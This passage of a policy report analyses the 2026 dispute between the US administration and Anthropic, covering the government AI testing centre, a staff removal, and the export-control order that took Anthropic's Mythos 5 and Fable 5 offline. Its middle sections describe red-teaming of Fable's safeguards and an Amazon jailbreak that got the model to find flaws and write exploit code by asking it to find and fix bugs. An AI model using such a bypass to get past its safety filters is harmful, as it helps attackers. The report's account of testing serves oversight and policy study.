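A concern about conflicts of interest would explain the timing better. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Amodei on 17 April about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic later described that day's talks with White House officials as "productive and constructive". Burns would have started work three days later as head of the body testing Mythos, and ethics rules would have limited his dealings with Anthropic,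 his recent employer. An official could have objected to that without being hostile to Anthropic. However, the government has not offered this explanation, and it could have assigned the Anthropic work to somebody else.

Transformer attributes the removal only "in part" to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, and the evidence supports about that much. Burns very probably lost the job because of his connection to the company. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is a less certain reason, because the reports attribute the decision to the White House, and Anthropic had also annoyed officials there by campaigning for AI regulation.

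### Whether the testing continued

Trump's order covered "all use" of Anthropic's technology and made no exception for evaluation. Testers have to use a model to test it, so a cautious official could have read the order as forbidding the centre's work on Claude. The centre's legal position was therefore unclear for almost four weeks, until Lin blocked the order on 26 March. No public record shows whether the centre stopped testing Claude in that time.

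The order interrupted related work at other agencies. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has weapons expertise that the centre lacks, told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company. GSA removed Claude from the USAi platform shortly before agreeing with the centre to evaluate models for it. GSA restored Claude after the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service.

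Rajan (2026), in the Reuters story *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, relayed a Politico report in mid-April that the centre was actively testing the hacking ability of Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. Lin had blocked the president's order 19 days earlier, although the headline suggests that officials were defying him. The government was reportedly obeying her ruling, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, and the designation that remained in force covered only the Pentagon's systems and contracts.

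The centre's 2024 agreement with Anthropic also appears to have survived. Neither side has announced its end. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models, and Fall had held technical meetings with Anthropic in June, during the dispute over export controls on the company's models. The centre kept expanding after Burns's removal, announcing agreements with three more developers twelve days after he left.

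The agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic could have ended the cooperation itself. Instead it briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. This supports the view that a developer will work with technical staff it trusts even while suing their superiors. But Anthropic also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because every agency that used Mythos made it harder for the Pentagon to present the company as a saboteur. Lin cited the Mythos talks as evidence against the government.

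Divisions within the administration also helped. One person familiar with the administration's thinking called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent had announced in March that the Treasury would stop using Claude, so his later role may have had more to do with Mythos's hacking ability than with sympathy for Anthropic. Officials who feared what Mythos could do to banks needed to know how well it worked.

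News reports in April said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos, although the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon gave them 180 days, which ended in early September, so the NSA's use may have fallen within the phase-out. The June 2026 order makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models, and the director cannot do that for Anthropic's models unless someone tests them.

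Both sides probably expect the NSA to keep evaluating Claude, because studying a product on an isolated computer is different from using it in military work, and Anthropic joined the government's testing framework in August. But the order covered "all" of the Pentagon's systems and networks, and the Pentagon has not published an exception for testing. A written exception would do the Pentagon no harm and would prevent an official who reads the ban literally from stopping the tests.

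### The effect on recruitment

Burns's removal may have hurt the centre more by discouraging applicants than by interrupting tests. A researcher who is considering leaving Anthropic for the centre now has to consider that she might resign, perhaps move to Washington, and then be dismissed by the White House within days because of her former employer. The risk is greatest for the most senior job. Paul Christiano still held his post in July, so officials had not removed everyone with past ties to the company.

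Nobody has published figures on applications to the centre, and the departures that ABC News reported in November could have many causes. The only other evidence is indirect. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. They come from the small group of experts the centre most needs to recruit.

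Neither of the centre's leaders since Burns came from a frontier developer. The administration may have preferred managers, but after Burns's removal it would be hard to persuade a leading researcher at Anthropic to take the post.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has separately put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry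 could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon dispute prompted its inquiries. OpenAI has had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, which makes retaliation less likely. The inquiries could still affect the centre, because a company that expects investigators to demand its documents may put less in writing about its models' faults, including in what it sends to the centre's testers.

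### Other developers

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported in March 2026 that no other AI company had faced sanctions equivalent to Anthropic's. Even DeepSeek, which several federal agencies have banned, had not been designated a supply-chain risk. CAISI can test DeepSeek's open models without the company's help, so a political dispute cannot cut off its access to them as it could with Claude.

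Officials seem to have objected to Anthropic in particular, not to frontier developers in general. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Burns had worked at OpenAI as well, but the published accounts mention no objection to that.

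The dispute with Anthropic is roughly comparable to Elon Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies, but the Pentagon awarded xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million the next month. That quarrel concerned the federal budget and ended quickly, whereas Anthropic has refused for a year to give up its two limits. The quarrel also could have disrupted little of the centre's work, because xAI had no announced testing agreement until May 2026.

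## Who decided on the release of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the government intervened three times in the release of American models. It influenced who could use Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and had OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 until July. According to news reports, the centre tested models in all three cases. Its findings seem to have affected how long the June and July restrictions lasted, but little evidence suggests that the findings led officials to impose the restrictions. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who had reasons to favour their own side.

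### Mythos in April

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The first twelve members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American software companies joined after Anthropic consulted the security agencies.

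Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had already told the government what Mythos could do (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic reportedly briefed CAISI, among other bodies (Forecast International, *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders*, 2026).

On 29 April an anonymous administration official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing capacity as the reasons.

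The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. Anthropic took several days to name them, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this. Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that Anthropic cut off the firm without needing a threat.

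By early June, officials were approving a private company's list of customers without a statute or published rule. The centre was testing Mythos's hacking ability during this period, but no public account links the test results to the opposition in April or the later approval. The argument was mainly about who would have the model, a question intelligence agencies can judge better than the centre's testers.

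### The order that took Mythos and Fable offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the June 2026 order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 was released to Glasswing members with fewer safeguards.

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

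| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | The US government, UK AISI and private testers attack Fable's safeguards, and none finds a universal jailbreak | Anthropic's statement |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. Officials had known the date and had not objected | Release documented; the rest from an anonymous source close to Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got around Fable's safeguards | Anonymous sources |
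| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Anonymous source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence for any foreign user | Anthropic's statement; reporters saw the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone | Documented |
| 15 June | Chris Fall, then head of the centre, holds technical meetings with Anthropic and officials | Press reports |
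| 26 June | Lutnick lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again | Letter quoted in the press |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Both sides |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable available worldwide | Documented |

Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the method Amazon discovered opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities. But Anthropic says the method led Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

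Anthropic was defending its own product, but people outside the company also supported it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, but the published accounts contain no technical finding that supports this.

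Officials were worried about foreign access before Amazon's call. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources. Gizmodo advised some caution about that report because Amazon's executive chairman owns the newspaper and Amazon's tip reportedly triggered the order. But the White House separately confirmed to Axios that it was concerned about foreign access, and Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

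A ban on foreign users is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals could use the same jailbreak. Lutnick seems to have wanted more than his letter demanded. When Amodei told him that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to an anonymous US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official also said that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction.

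Before the letter, Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. But Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, an ally of Sacks, pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

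### What the centre found, and when it mattered

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer concluded that the tests the centre ran days before the takedown had little influence on the outcome.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, described a larger role for the centre. He told a House committee in July that the order was not "based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were the centre's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His testimony is the best evidence against Transformer's account because he spoke on the record. However, he did not say what the centre had found or whether it had recommended the controls, and he was defending a decision that critics blamed on Jassy's call.

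The centre also probably lacked the time to evaluate Amazon's method thoroughly. Officials gave Anthropic its 90-minute deadline the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Between those two events, the centre could have repeated the attack, but it could hardly have tested how far the method worked on other kinds of hacking or whether competing models had the same weakness.

The centre had more influence over the return of the models. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but the centre and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them. If the official's account is right, the centre's technical judgement helped keep a major product off the market until its developer improved it.

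Anthropic gives a more favourable account of its safeguards, saying that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because safeguards that are strong overall may still have a gap. But if the centre already thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its findings were a weak reason for withdrawing Fable. Because publication halted in June, outsiders cannot check either account against the centre's own words.

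### The terms on which access returned

The first relief, on 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for listed partners, and exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the order also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos.

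Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which Anthropic passes to its weaker Opus 4.8 model, so the settlement made Fable somewhat less useful.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The computing power could help the centre considerably, given its small budget. Anthropic says these commitments continue and expand its existing work, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether officials demanded them.

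Anthropic, Amazon and other companies are also drafting a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria but probably high on the third, since it largely consisted of asking the model to find and fix flaws in a program. Such a score would not have settled the argument in June, but officials and the company could have used it to identify what they disagreed about.

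### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models. On 24 June Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An anonymous source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Tom's Hardware, also citing anonymous sources, describes the call as a warning not to release the model without that approval.

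The White House offices of Cairncross and of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the release. The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would begin with a small group, and customers needed government clearance to join, according to Fortune (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations received the preview. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

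Over the next week and a half, OpenAI and officials held further technical discussions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad release. The source said that the centre had done the testing and that OpenAI's experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

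This account gives the centre a larger role than Transformer's account, which calls it peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve the model. Both accounts could be true if the centre ran the tests and other officials decided how to act on the results. The tests may also have prompted some of the changes that Altman says OpenAI made during the review.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the June 2026 order, but is hard to reconcile with officials choosing which customers could use GPT-5.6. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick had also said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve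 Fable 5".

### Evidence, power and decision in each case

An asterisk marks a point that rests on anonymous sources.

| | Mythos Preview, from April | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the technical evidence | Anthropic, UK AISI and the centre* | Amazon, Anthropic, the centre and the NSA* | OpenAI and the centre* |
| Who held the legal power | Anthropic chose its customers; the Commerce Department threatened export controls | The Commerce Department, under a disputed reading of export law | OpenAI could release the model; the Commerce Department had the same disputed power but did not use it |
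| Who decided | Anthropic on the first release; the White House had a strong influence on later access* | Lutnick signed the order, at Trump's direction* | OpenAI formally, after requests from two White House offices and Lutnick* |
| What the centre contributed | Tests,* with no known effect on the decision | Tests before the order; with the NSA, rejection of Anthropic's first fixes* | The tests that preceded the broad release* |

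### Why Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI

Anthropic had to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline under threat of criminal penalties. Selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. OpenAI received a request, limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers and waited 13 days for a full release. Unlike Fable 5, GPT-5.6 was not yet in public use, so the government could delay it without a recall. OpenAI had also just seen how the government treated Anthropic when it argued.

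Differences in risk could explain why the government acted on these models and not on others. An official told Axios on 13 June that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and the administration's later intervention over GPT-5.6, because it was comparable to Mythos, is consistent with that. But risk does not explain the severity of the order well. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a more serious kind of failure than the narrow one Anthropic describes, and the government imposed no similar order on OpenAI. Officials could answer that a jailbreak matters more in a stronger model.

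The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible reason for the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them by saying that each day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. A White House official told Axios that the quarrel was "completely unrelated", and Sacks also denied a link. Bessent and Wiles had helped repair relations with Anthropic during the spring, yet Bessent was among those who asked it to withdraw Fable, which is some evidence that the controls were not simply revenge.

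Personal distrust seems to have mattered more, though a developer's attitude is a poor measure of whether its model is safe. Officials complained that Anthropic dismissed their concerns, and one told Axios, "They screwed us." Fox Business reported that the government had told Anthropic to expect the launch to be the first test of the June 2026 order. Anthropic says that officials had explicitly approved Fable, that they gave it no details in the first call, and that it never refused to fix a problem. One person familiar with the administration's thinking said that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks was impossible, the solution might simply be a change in the company's attitude.

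The best explanation for the government's actions is that it was improvising. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes, disrupted the NSA's work, and barred some of the company's employees from the model they might have needed to repair. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review. Axios reported that Cairncross and Bessent also disagreed about how involved the Treasury should be. The risk probably drew the government's attention to all these models, while distrust of Anthropic made a harsh response more likely. An established procedure would have made the outcome depend less on either side's temper.

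### What export-control law can do to a model

Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from leaving the country without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to agree to the letter.

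The bureau has often used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips to China, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls this breadth "without precedent", although it thinks the government had a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for excluding civilians in countries such as Canada.

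The letter also reached people inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents. Suppose a French engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa asks Fable to repair a program. The government could argue that Anthropic has exported something to France, and it matters a great deal what that is:

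- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the model, are the clearest example of technology. But they stay on the provider's servers, and the engineer never receives them.
- **The model's answer** might count if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as hacking software, as Rozenshtein suggests. An ordinary repair to a program would not.
- **Access to the model** is the weakest case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and calls it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and a reply as a release of technology.

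The government's best reply is that access can amount to a transfer, because a foreign developer can query a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, is a real danger, and Anthropic itself has complained about it. However, the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

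Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind his letter and whether he had followed the legal process for controlling a new technology. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether access could be restored (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a court to rule.

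A power can be effective even if its legal basis is doubtful. A company that receives such a letter must obey or risk prosecution, and can lose weeks of sales before a judge considers whether the letter is lawful. Anthropic publicly rejected the government's reasoning but took its models offline within five hours, without waiting for a court ruling.

The June 2026 order leaves export powers intact. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary path. A developer with a model as strong as Mythos can therefore refuse a review, but it risks a forced withdrawal after launch, and most developers would rather wait two weeks. One person told Axios that the June letter had created a "de-facto licensing regime".

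The threat has limits. Export law applies to foreign persons, so a developer that could reliably check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, though it would still have to lock out many of its own researchers. The government also loses most of its leverage over an open model once the developer publishes it, because it cannot recall copies that people around the world have downloaded.

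This pressure gives developers a stronger reason to bring their models to the centre before release. But if the bureau relies on the centre's assessments, as Kessler's testimony implies, developers also have more to fear from revealing a weakness to the centre.
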